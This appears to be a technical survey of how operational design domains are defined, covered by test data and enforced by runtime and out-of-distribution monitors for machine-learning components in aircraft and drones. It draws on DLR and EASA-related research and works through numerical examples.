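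The novelty arises because the ODD has only two parameters, altitude and Mach number. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft moving at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold air. If all the training data come from one climate, the same altitude and Mach number can correspond to a different true airspeed in operation than in training. In the example, the model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft and gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. The size of that gap is only for illustration, and a real novelty of this kind would be smaller and harder to spot. At 14,000 ft, air 30 °C warmer than standard lowers the Mach number for a given true airspeed by about 5%, for instance from 0.300 to 0.284.

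An ODD monitor misses such cases because it computes its verdict $g(z)$ only from $z$, the values of the listed parameters as the software receives them. Let $u$ be everything else, such as the air temperature or the true altitude. Two situations $(z,u_1)$ and $(z,u_2)$ always get the same verdict, however much $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ. Suppose that 5% of the take-offs with Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft happen in air too warm for the model. Every choice of $g$ either accepts this input and misses all of the 5%, or rejects it and also refuses the 95% that the model could have handled.

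Kaakai and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They reason that if the software could detect a novelty in flight, the designers would have included the relevant feature among the parameters, and the data would no longer be a novelty. Stated this way, the conclusion is close to true by definition, but it still implies that an ODD monitor can be no better than the ODD it enforces. Tightening the limits on the existing parameters helps only if the bad cases cluster near those limits.

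A camera image contains far more information than a list of weather and position values, so a monitor that compares whole images with the training data might flag the crosses on a closed runway even if no ODD parameter covers them. A monitor for the take-off model has no such extra information to use, because the model's entire input is two numbers.

For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues propose dissimilar or independent inputs that the software can compare. Comparing the scaled value of 2,000 ft with a satellite-based altitude of 20,000 ft would reveal the error, provided that the satellite-based altitude does not pass through the same faulty conversion. A range check on the altitude before the conversion would also catch this error, so the position of a check in the processing chain matters.

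There are fewer ways to handle novelties. When the model's response goes out of its normal range, the software can mask it, replace it or hand over to another function. Otherwise, engineers have to address the problem earlier, by searching more carefully for parameters during development. They find the novelties this search misses through testing or by analysing flight records, and can then add the missing parameter.

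### Starting from requirements or from recorded data

EASA expects experts in the system and in the constituent to review the list of parameters, their ranges and their dependencies for correctness and completeness, but it does not prescribe a method for producing the list. DLR researchers published two quite different methods in 2026.

Werner and colleagues work from the top down. They first describe who will use the system and in what situations, then write the OD, then break the system into functions and identify which of them use machine learning. For each of these functions, they ask which OD attributes matter. They then translate the attributes into quantities that the machine-learning constituent receives, add the characteristics of its sensors, and draw a diagram of everything involved in an encounter to look for omissions. They also use standards and existing datasets as checks.

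For VCAS, the diagram yielded one new attribute, the pilot's reaction time. Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in the ODD for HCAS, the constituent that gives horizontal advice, compared with six in the ODD that the MLEAP project had defined for the same use case. The additional attributes include the type of aircraft and how fast it can turn. If the ODD did not specify the type, the training data could include helicopters, which move differently, and no monitor would have a basis for rejecting them.

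The longer list is an improvement, but it still falls short of a full ODD. Of the 16 attributes in the VCAS table, seven are constants and the other nine have no distribution, because Werner and colleagues expect to add the distributions after collecting data. Their table format cannot express conditions that involve several parameters, so it can represent only the union of all ranges. They also chose convenient values for two of the attributes, assuming no error in satellite positions and a pilot reaction time of zero. The second assumption is a large one, because at the highest vertical speeds in the ODD, two aircraft approach each other by more than 800 ft in the five seconds that a pilot might take to respond.

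Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start at the other end, from recorded states of the system. Each recorded state $x_i$ becomes an anchor, and the method computes how close any other state $x$ lies to it:

$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right),\qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\left(1-\alpha_i(x)\right)$$

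The affinity $\alpha_i$ is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the matrix $\Sigma_i$. The second formula combines the affinities, so a state with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two anchors has a total affinity of $1-0.4\times0.4=0.84$. The state belongs to the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out recorded states to choose the threshold, so that a new state from the same source falls outside the domain with at most a set probability, such as 10%. If engineers know of states that must stay outside, the method reduces the influence of nearby anchors until the affinity at those states is low enough.

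A simpler way to enclose recorded data is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. However, it also encloses any gap in the middle of the data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the VCAS data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the anchor method 4.2%. When the anchor method also received examples from the removed region as states to exclude, it accepted only 0.55%.

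They also compared the derived domains with known ones, using 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted lay inside the known domain. But at the threshold for 10% wrongful exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the known VCAS domain and 46% of those inside the HCAS domain, because the recorded flights had never covered much of the permitted space. A monitor built on such a conservative domain would reject many inputs that the written specification allows.

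Christensen and colleagues note that dense data do not make a condition safe. The method includes an unsafe condition in the domain if it occurs often in the records, and excludes a harmless one that nobody recorded. It also covers only recorded quantities. If nobody logged the air temperature, no arrangement of anchors will show that it matters, so this method cannot detect novelties either.

The two methods reflect a disagreement about the level at which to define an ODD. In the road-vehicle industry, where the term originated, an ODD describes the conditions for a whole vehicle, usually through scenarios such as driving at night in rain. Pilots, operators and safety engineers can understand a description at this level and act on it, for example by avoiding fog. Kaakai and colleagues instead describe the ODD through the data that the constituent and the model receive, because the model's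 answer depends on these data. A camera on a vibrating mount delivers blurred images even in perfect weather, and an ODD defined only by weather would admit them. But an operator would struggle to decide which flights to cancel from an ODD defined as a region of brightness and blur values.

EASA wants both levels, with the system's conditions in the OD and the constituent's in the ODD, and it requires applicants to trace parameters from one to the other where they correspond. This settles most of the dispute about level, but not which description should take precedence when they conflict. Werner and colleagues find EASA's text unclear on whether designers may derive an ODD from collected data, and they choose to derive theirs from requirements. A domain derived from requirements would exclude the cargo aircraft's take-offs at Mach 0.45 until someone changed the requirement, whereas one drawn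 around flight records would grow to include them as soon as there were enough, even if nobody had decided that the function was safe there.

The second behaviour seems better for a safety function. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument. Recorded data are most useful for testing the written ODD. Frequent records outside its limits suggest a missing requirement, and large empty regions inside them suggest either a missing dependency or a need for more data.

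### Covering the domain with tests

However well an ODD is defined, developers still have to show that their data cover it. EASA asks for datasets to be complete, meaning that they sufficiently cover the whole space of the ODD, and representative, meaning that their distribution resembles that of the inputs in real use. Its guidance sets no numerical threshold for either property.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measure the completeness of data by dividing the ODD into a grid and counting the cells that the data cover. They divide the range of each parameter into bins, and each cell combines one bin from every parameter. A cell is covered if the data contain at least one point in it, and the data are complete only if they cover every relevant cell.

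The difficulty is the number of cells. For VCAS they use 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the time to the closest approach and 9 for the previous advice:

$$100\times32\times32\times60\times9=55{,}296{,}000$$

They first assume that the intruder flies level and leave out the previous advice, on the grounds that it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. That reduces the grid to $100\times32\times60=192{,}000$ cells. They then remove cells in which a collision is physically out of reach. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 ft per minute, and 100 ft as the separation below which two aircraft count as nearly colliding, the largest height difference that can still lead to a conflict in $\tau$ seconds is

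$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\;100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{ft}$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this gives a limit of 633 ft, and cells with a greater height difference are removed. At about 26 seconds or more before the closest approach, the whole 1,500 ft range remains relevant. The last step removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. These steps leave 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than before.

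The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is no criticism of the method, but it shows that even a large dataset can miss most cells. The list of the 74,415 missing cells is more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn each cell into a new scenario. Random sampling would be slower. Even if all 76,416 cells were equally likely, hitting every one would take about 900,000 independent samples on average, and in practice some cells are far rarer than others.

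The reductions deserve more scrutiny than the final percentage. The physical limit on height difference is sound if the speeds used to derive it are right. By far the largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, depends on the decision to ignore both the advice already given and intruders that climb or descend. Removing diverging encounters assumes that they are harmless, but a faulty network could advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, and tests that skip these cells would not find that fault.

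A single test point is enough to cover a cell, which spans 30 ft of height, 200 ft per minute of vertical speed and one second. Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage shows only that a test took place in the cell, not that the behaviour was correct. They describe the study as a proof of concept. An ODD for a camera would have many more parameters, and each further parameter with 50 bins multiplies the number of cells by 50. They propose grouping related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, but their example was too small to test this.

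A companion paper deals with representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the distribution of each parameter in the data with a target distribution. The chi-squared test, one of the methods that EASA suggests for this purpose, turned out to be useless on so large a dataset. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which is almost perfectly uniform by construction, because with enough data any tiny deviation becomes statistically significant. They therefore measure the size of the deviation instead. One of their two measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

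$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of data that the target assigns to a bin and $Q(x)$ the share actually found there. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows when the data are thin where the target expects many. By the thresholds that Stefani and colleagues propose, a value below 0.05 is excellent and one of 0.5 or more is a failure.

The time to closest approach scored 0.0002. Relative altitude scored 1.04 and failed, although the data spanned 93% of its range, enough to pass a check of the range alone, and filled about 90% of its bins. Most of the simulated encounters took place within 500 ft of the same altitude, whereas the target was to spread them across the whole range, from 2,800 ft below to 2,800 ft above.

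The other measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the ratio of the chi-squared statistic to the number of samples. The same altitude data scored 0.17, which counts as good. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the data. Under that formula, the share of samples that would have to change bins to match the target is at most half of V, or about 8% here, and data with so sharp a peak should need a much larger correction. The lenient rating should be explained before anyone relies on it.

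The target distributions are a larger source of uncertainty. Stefani and colleagues had no representative operational data, so they used expert judgement to assume a normal distribution for some parameters and a uniform one for others. A failing score may therefore result from poor data or a poor assumption. They also test each parameter separately and don't examine the joint distribution, so data could match every target without ever combining a high closing speed with a short warning time.

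Completeness and representativeness also conflict to some extent. Adding scenarios to fill rare cells makes rare conditions more common in the dataset than in operation, but those cells stay nearly empty if the dataset keeps realistic frequencies. Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and completeness second, and repeat the cycle whenever they add data. Weighting each region's error by how often the region occurs in operation, as in the fog example, avoids the conflict but again requires a trustworthy distribution.

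Every coverage figure also depends on the limits set for the ODD's parameters. The DLR papers use three different limits for relative altitude in the vertical system's ODD, 1,500, 2,800 and 10,000 ft, partly because the first two serve only to demonstrate a method. With 30 ft bins, the widest limits would need 667 altitude bins, while the narrowest would need 100, so the same simulations would cover a much smaller share of the wider grid. Adding a parameter has an even larger effect. If air temperature were added to the take-off ODD in ten bins, a dataset from a single climate that had covered every cell of the old grid might cover only a tenth of the new one.

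## Checking measured conditions against the domain's limits

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares current flight conditions with the domain's limits and decides whether the system may use the ML model. It measures most of these conditions with sensors other than the one that feeds the model because, as Dario and colleagues note, software cannot always determine them from the image. For example, a satellite receiver provides altitude and speed, which a camera does not measure directly.

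*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that DLR built for a drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network searches the drone's camera images for people on the landing site. The network's ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 m above the ground, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, over part of one airfield. The OD of the whole system extends to 100 m and 15 m/s. The team set the ODD limits from the available training images and engineering judgement. Above 50 m a person fills too few pixels, high speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes the perspective. In flight tests, the network performed far better within these limits than across all flights.

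### From sensor readings to a verdict

The monitor needs readings from the moment the camera took each image. Sensors deliver data at different rates, so a reading rarely matches the image's time exactly. If position and attitude arrive five times a second, the latest reading can be 200 milliseconds old. A drone climbing at 3 m/s gains only 0.6 m in that time, but one rolling at 30 degrees per second turns by 6 degrees, more than half of the permitted 10. The acceptable age of a reading therefore depends on how fast the parameter can change.

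The monitor then compares each reading with its range and checks any dependencies. Sometimes choosing the right parameter turns a dependency into a simple range. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues limit the distance along the approach to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles and the vertical path angle to between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. If both are measured from the same point on the runway, the permitted height is 213 to 369 m at the far end and about 6 to 10 m at the near end. With separate ranges for height and distance, a monitor would also accept an aircraft 300 m above the threshold.

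Other dependencies between conditions need their own rules. The ground moves across a downward-facing camera's view at a rate of roughly speed divided by height, so flying at 10 m/s causes 2.5 times as much motion blur at 20 m as at 50 m. The DLR ODD treats speed and height separately. A stricter version could limit the ratio of speed to height to 0.3 per second, which would allow 10 m/s at 50 m but only 6 m/s at 20 m.

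Dario and colleagues place the ODD monitor before the model, so a rejected image never reaches it. On the DLR drone, the network processes every image, and a software switch uses its detections only if the monitors accept the conditions. Checking first saves computing time and leaves no unsafe output that another program could use by mistake. Running the network and monitors in parallel avoids the wait for the monitors and makes it possible to record how the model behaves outside its domain, but safety then also depends on the switch.

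### Height above ground and geofences

The monitor has to calculate some parameters. The drone's satellite receiver gives altitude relative to the WGS-84 ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, but the size of a person in the image depends on height above the ground. The monitor therefore uses a stored map to look up the terrain elevation at the drone's position and subtracts it from the satellite altitude.

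The drone's altitude and the map's elevation must be measured from the same reference surface. Many maps give elevation above sea level, which in central Germany differs from height above the ellipsoid by about 45 m. Subtracting a sea-level elevation from an altitude above the ellipsoid would make a drone at 30 m appear to be at 75 m. The map must also show the surface from which the drone's height should be measured. If it records only bare ground, a drone 30 m above a landing site on top of a 20 m building has a calculated height of 50 m.

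A network trained on images of people standing on grass may do badly over a city. It is harder to measure whether scenery resembles the training data, so the DLR monitor uses the drone's position as a proxy. A geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, keeps the drone over the airfield, where the team could expect a fairly uniform background. The team used four overlapping geofences for different parts of the mission.

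*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) gives a simple algorithm for detecting a breach of the fence. The algorithm draws a line between the last two positions and tests whether it crosses any edge of the fence. The edge tests are independent, so suitable hardware can run them all at once. Software can also estimate the time until a breach from the distance to the fence and the speed. A drone 60 m from the fence and flying straight towards it at 10 m/s would reach it in six seconds.

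A geofence restricts where the aircraft is, so it is only a rough proxy for what the ground looks like. Snow or parked vehicles can make the scene inside the fence unfamiliar, and a similar airfield outside it might be suitable.

### Turning the specification into a program

If programmers write these rules by hand, they must change the code whenever the ODD changes. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues instead generate the rules from a formal model. An expert uses a graphical tool to arrange the environment, fixed objects and aircraft in a tree, and gives each element attributes with permitted ranges. These ranges form the OD, and the expert selects narrower ones for the ODD. The tool exports the ODD as a structured text file, and a second program turns each limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring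 data streams.

An RTLola specification names the input streams, such as successive altitude readings, and defines output streams calculated from them. A trigger sends a message when a condition becomes true. In plain pseudocode, the rules for the DLR drone might look like this:

```
for each new image:
    height = satellite altitude - terrain elevation
    if any reading is missing or too old:     reject
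    if height < 20 m or height > 50 m:        reject
    if speed > 10 m/s:                        reject
    if camera angle is over 10 degrees:       reject
    if position is outside the geofence:      reject
    otherwise:                                accept
```

An engineer maps the generated rules to the aircraft's data by hand. The ODD specifies a height of 20 to 50 m, but the drone's log records altitude in millimetres above sea level. With the altitude converted to metres and the airfield's height added to the limits, the published rules use 200 and 230 m. Anyone who forgot the conversion would notice quickly, because a reading of 215,000 would exceed the upper limit. A 10 m error in the airfield's height would be harder to spot, since it would only shift the permitted range to 10–40 m or 30–60 m.

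RTLola also requires engineers to decide how to combine sensors with different rates. A rule that adds two streams can wait until both have new values. If it runs whenever either stream gets a new value, RTLola's checker rejects it unless the engineer specifies what to use for the other stream, such as its last value. The engineer can also average the readings over a fixed period. Using the last value is convenient, but it can hide the fact that a sensor has stopped.

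Schirmer recommends making monitors tolerate brief glitches, such as a sudden jump in satellite position. One example in the thesis counts consecutive altitude violations so that a trigger can wait for more than ten. At five readings a second, the eleventh violation comes two seconds after the first, and an aircraft climbing at 3 m/s gains 6 m in that time. Filtering out false alarms therefore uses up some of the safety margin.

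### Review and testing

The main advantage of such rules is that engineers can specify, review and test them like other airborne software. A reviewer can trace the 50 m limit from the ODD to the rule that enforces it, and a tester can try values just above and below the limit. The monitor's behaviour does not depend on training examples. Dario and colleagues therefore consider that rule-based monitors can be verified and certified.

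Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues report in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* how this worked at Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. They tested monitors on recorded flights, in software simulation, on the aircraft's hardware and in test flights. Each stage delivered data differently, so they converted the data in a separate layer and kept the specification unchanged. Evidence about the rules from one stage therefore still applied in the next. Not every monitor went through all four stages, but each went through at least two.

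RTLola can also translate specifications into circuits for a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers configure for a particular task. According to Schirmer, a flight test of a geofence monitor on such a chip demonstrated constant memory use and guaranteed execution times, both of which are harder to establish for ordinary software.

A precise specification can still be wrong. Schirmer considers specifications less error-prone than handwritten monitors, but finds that their errors are often subtler. An extension of the language lets engineers add assertions, for example that the system never deploys a parachute during a landing approach, and a tool tries to prove them before flight. This check can find contradictory rules, but it can't establish that 50 m was the right limit for the model.

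### Allowing for measurement error and reaction time

If the ODD ends at 50 m, a monitor that rejects only readings above 50 m is too lenient. If the error is symmetric, half the readings taken at a true height of exactly 50 m will be below the limit. Suppose the error in the calculated height is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m. This could result from independent errors with standard deviations of 1.6 m in the satellite altitude and 1.2 m in the map, because $\sqrt{1.6^2+1.2^2}=2$.

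The designers want a 99.9% chance of rejecting a reading taken at the limit. In a normal distribution, 99.9% of values lie above the point 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the monitor must reject readings above

$$50-3.09\times2\approx43.8\ \text{m}$$

The aircraft may also keep climbing while the system reacts. At 3 m/s with a reaction time of one second, it gains another 3 m, which lowers the threshold to about 40.8 m. The general formula is

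$$h_{\text{reject}}=L-z\sigma-vt$$

where $L$ is the limit, $z$ the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $v$ the climb rate and $t$ the reaction time. The lower limit of 20 m needs the same allowances in the other direction.

| Allowance | Accepted readings | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 50 m | 30 m |
| Measurement error | 26.2 to 43.8 m | 17.6 m |
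| Measurement error and one second of climb or descent at 3 m/s | 29.2 to 40.8 m | 11.6 m |

The full margins leave only 39% of the original range. The monitor would reject about a third of the readings from a drone hovering at a true height of 40 m, well inside the ODD, and about one in 280 even at 35 m, the middle of the range. The retained fractions multiply across parameters, so if speed, pitch and roll each lost 20% of their ranges, they and height together would retain only about a fifth of the original domain. The effect on actual flights depends on how much time they spend near the limits.

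A monitor could subtract an allowance based on the measured climb rate instead of the worst case, which would leave hovering aircraft more of the range. It could also issue a warning before it rejects an input. In the DLR toolchain, warnings start 5 m inside each height limit. With the error assumed here, a warning threshold of 45 m would catch 99.4% of readings taken at a true height of 50 m, before any allowance for movement.

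Position limits need margins too. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, tells drone operators to consider navigation accuracy, deviations from the intended path and map errors when they define the volume for a flight. This guidance applies to the whole operation, not specifically to machine learning. Schirmer shows that enlarging such buffers can rule out a flight. With buffers of 150 and 170 m, the permitted area remained in one piece. Increasing the larger buffer to 250 m split the area at a narrow point and left no permitted route from the start to the destination.

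Averaging can reduce random error, but it introduces a delay. The mean of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 m instead of 2 m, which reduces the required margin by 3.1 m. But if the readings are half a second apart, their average age is 0.75 seconds, and in a climb of 3 m/s the mean is about 2.3 m too low, which offsets most of that reduction. Averaging also does not reduce a constant calibration error, because all four readings contain it.

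*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends Lola, RTLola's predecessor, to track the two kinds of error separately. The monitor calculates a range of possible values and raises an alarm if the share of that range beyond the limit reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if the limit is 50 m and the true height could be anywhere from 39 to 51 m, one twelfth of the range, or 8.3%, is above the limit. The monitor would raise an alarm with a threshold of 1% but not with one of 10%.

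Keeping the errors separate prevents some unnecessary alarms. When the software subtracts one reading from another to calculate a climb, a constant calibration error cancels out, but simple ranges would count it twice. Each new reading adds another random error to store, so Finkbeiner and colleagues merge these errors into a slightly wider range to save memory. For alarm thresholds up to 50%, merging never suppresses an alarm that the exact calculation would have raised. In simulations of a moving robot, the best merging method had a false-positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% for simple ranges. The method needs fixed bounds on the errors, so it can't directly use a normal distribution, which is unbounded.

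### Unmeasured conditions, faulty sensors and corrupted images

Dario and colleagues' ODD requires distinctive runway markings, an unobstructed view of the runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because their image collection has no data on the weather or lighting. An aircraft within the position and attitude limits could therefore fly into fog without the monitor detecting a violation.

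Other sources can fill some of these gaps. A database can list runways with suitable markings, although it may miss a recent closure. Weather reports can cover fog, but an hourly report from the airport gives little information about a patch halfway along the approach. A broad term can also be broken down into measurable quantities, which only helps if the aircraft has sensors for them. For example, Torens and colleagues cite a proposal from road-vehicle research that defines light rain by droplet size and rate of rainfall.

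Torens and colleagues conclude in their paper on generated monitors that the system can't safely use the ML component when no source can establish a required condition. The same applies if the necessary sensor fails. This is the right default, but applying it strictly would rule out any ODD with an unmeasured condition. Designers can assign the check to a pilot, or train and test the model under the condition so that the ODD no longer has to exclude it. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe simulations of rain, snow, fog and changing daylight that they are developing to test the edges of an ODD and refine its limits. Such tests could help show which unmeasured conditions matter most.

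Wrong readings need a separate check. Kaakai and colleagues propose comparing independent sources for inliers, and this comparison also needs a margin. If two height sensors have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 m. To keep false alarms to one in a thousand comparisons, the monitor must tolerate differences of up to about 9.3 m. Smaller faults can go undetected, so the height limit still needs its own margin.

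Comparison also fails when both readings share a fault. On the DLR drone, the height calculation and the geofence both use satellite position, so one bad position can make both wrong. A rule can at least detect poor reception, and one of Schirmer's examples warns when the average number of satellites over a second falls below seven. Baumeister and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement for collision avoidance. Because attackers can fake the position messages that other aircraft broadcast, the applicable standard requires a different type of sensor to check them. Independence also depends on the computers involved. Torens and colleagues left this out of their flight tests and ran the network and its monitors on one computer.

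Even with perfect readings of the flight conditions, a monitor can't tell from them whether the image is corrupted. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to runway images without changing the recorded position and attitude, so their ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The DLR team produced a similar fault in flight by putting three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and camera angle were all within their limits while the network received blurred images.

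## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A monitor has to examine the image itself to detect the blur from a taped lens. Dario and colleagues separate three questions about an input. The first is whether the flight conditions lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). The second is whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The third is whether the input is out of model scope (OMS), meaning that this particular model gets it wrong. The answers can differ, as in these invented examples for a runway detector designed for clear daylight approaches from up to 3 nautical miles.

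| Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model right? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A clear approach to a runway much like those in training |
| Yes | Yes | No | A similar image in which the model misses the runway for no obvious reason |
| Yes | No | Yes | A desert runway that the model finds, although every training runway lay in grassland |
| Yes | No | No | Another desert runway, whose pale surface the model takes for sand |
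| No | Yes | Yes or no | An approach from 4 nautical miles, when the training set happens to include that distance |
| No | No | Yes or no | A landing at night |

In practice, images that resemble the training data often fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public collection of runway images, and found that only 7,868 met their limits on position and attitude. They removed the rest before training so that the training distribution would lie inside the ODD.

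Researchers disagree about the boundary between OOD and OMS monitoring. Much of the literature calls any method that looks for foreign data an OOD detector, even if it reads the model's internal values. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for monitors that read only the input, because an unusual internal value can come from an unusual image or from the model handling an ordinary one badly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses the two terms for ways of scoring a monitor, and engineers can score the same program either way. The narrower usage is useful in practice because it singles out monitors that can run before the model and stay valid when engineers retrain the model on the same data, whereas monitors that read internal values need refitting.

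### Statistics of the whole image

The simplest monitors reduce an image to a few numbers. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and chose four image properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Property | Calculation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze, if low |
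| Entropy | Variety of grey values, divided by its maximum | Poor contrast, if low |
| Edges | Share of pixels with a value of 25 or more after a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness | Blur, if low |

For the entropy, the software counts how often each of the 256 grey values occurs. If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with value $i$, then

$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{255}p(i)\log_2 p(i)$$

The maximum is 8, when all values are equally common. An image that is half black and half white has $H=1$, or 0.125 after scaling.

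The DLR team calculates these numbers for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property. A beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has density proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. If the brightness of the training images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the matching distribution has $a=b=12$, and its middle 98% runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. A monitor that cuts off 1% at each end would reject an image with a brightness of 0.2.

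Dario and colleagues use the same four properties and reject an image if any of them is outside its interval, so each check adds false alarms. If each check rejects 2% of ordinary images and the properties are independent, the four together reject 7.8% of them ($1-0.98^4$).

An interval also accepts everything between its ends. If half the training images show midday and half show night, a dusk image falls within the brightness range, although no training image shows dusk. The statistics also contain little information about the picture's content. Shuffling the pixels of a runway image would change its edge count but not its brightness, saturation or entropy.

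Cima and colleagues suggest calculating such metrics separately for parts of the image, since glare can hide an aircraft in one corner while the whole-image average looks normal. They also warn about software that corrects brightness before the check, because a dark image brightened to the usual level passes but may still lack the detail of a well-exposed one.

### Distances that account for correlation

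Separate intervals ignore how properties vary together. Images with varied grey values often have many edges too, so high entropy with few edges can be suspicious even when neither number is extreme. To judge the properties jointly, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point $x$ lies from the training mean $\mu$ relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

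$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances of the features and their covariances. For two standardised features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8, the formula becomes

$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2-1.6\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{0.36}$$

Take an image with entropy 1.5 standard deviations above average and an edge count 1.5 below. It passes both one-dimensional checks, since 99% of a normal distribution lies within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean. Its squared distance is

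$$\frac{2.25+3.6+2.25}{0.36}=22.5$$

If both features are 1.5 above average, the middle term changes sign and the squared distance is only 2.5. With two normally distributed features, 99% of the training data have a squared distance below 9.21, so the monitor accepts the image at (1.5, 1.5) and rejects the one at (1.5, −1.5). About 29% of the training data lie farther out than the accepted image, but about one point in 77,000 lies farther out than the rejected one.

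The joint check can also be more lenient. The point (2.7, 2.7) fails both one-dimensional checks, but its squared distance is 8.1.

The method assumes that the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. The cut-off of 9.21 also assumes normal distributions, though engineers can instead set it using images held out of the fit. In the example with midday and night images, the mean lies between the two groups, so a dusk image would have a distance near zero.

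### Reconstructing the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns its own summary of an image. One half, the encoder $E$, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder $D$, tries to rebuild the image from that list. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error

$$e(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

on the training images. In flight, the monitor rejects an image if its error exceeds a threshold, for example the value that 99% of held-out ordinary images stay below.

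The method assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. This is plausible for a strange object, whose details the decoder never learned to reproduce, but less plausible for dense fog, because a nearly uniform image has little detail to lose. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system that used a variant of the autoencoder to flag unfamiliar camera images. Its designers did not treat the autoencoder as a trusted component, so they did not rely on it to enforce safety.

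### The model's internal features

A monitor can read the model's intermediate values instead of the pixels. These internal features describe shapes and textures that matter for the task, so the distance between two images' features can reflect scene content better than average brightness does.

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the features of many training images and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th closest stored example. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The dusk image between midday and night is far from all its neighbours, so the monitor can reject it. The drawback is the memory and computing time the method needs. With 2,048 features per image, 10,000 stored images amount to about 20 million numbers.

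Box abstraction takes less computation. For each feature, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values from training and rejects an input if any feature falls outside its range. One large box has the same weakness as separate intervals and would accept the point (1.5, −1.5) from the Mahalanobis example. Dario and colleagues therefore group the training features and draw a smaller box around each group. They take the features from the layer just before the model's output and use only those from correct detections.

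Guérin and colleagues tested whether a box monitor works better when it is built without the training images that the model misclassifies, which are often outliers that enlarge the boxes. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across 54 test scenarios, a simple box monitor built from all the training images caught an average of 75% of the errors. Leaving out the misclassified images raised this to 77%, and the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

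*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check. Engineers first identify the internal features that the final part of the network uses to compute its output values. If an image does not activate those features, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence seems high. This check defines model scope by how the network reaches an answer, whereas Guérin and colleagues define it only by whether the answer is correct. It would therefore reject a correct answer that the network reached without the expected features.

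### Confidence and energy

The model's final scores require the least extra computation. One monitor rejects an input if its highest confidence from softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into confidences, is too low. An energy monitor uses the scores $h_k$ before that conversion:

$$E=-\ln\sum_k e^{h_k}$$

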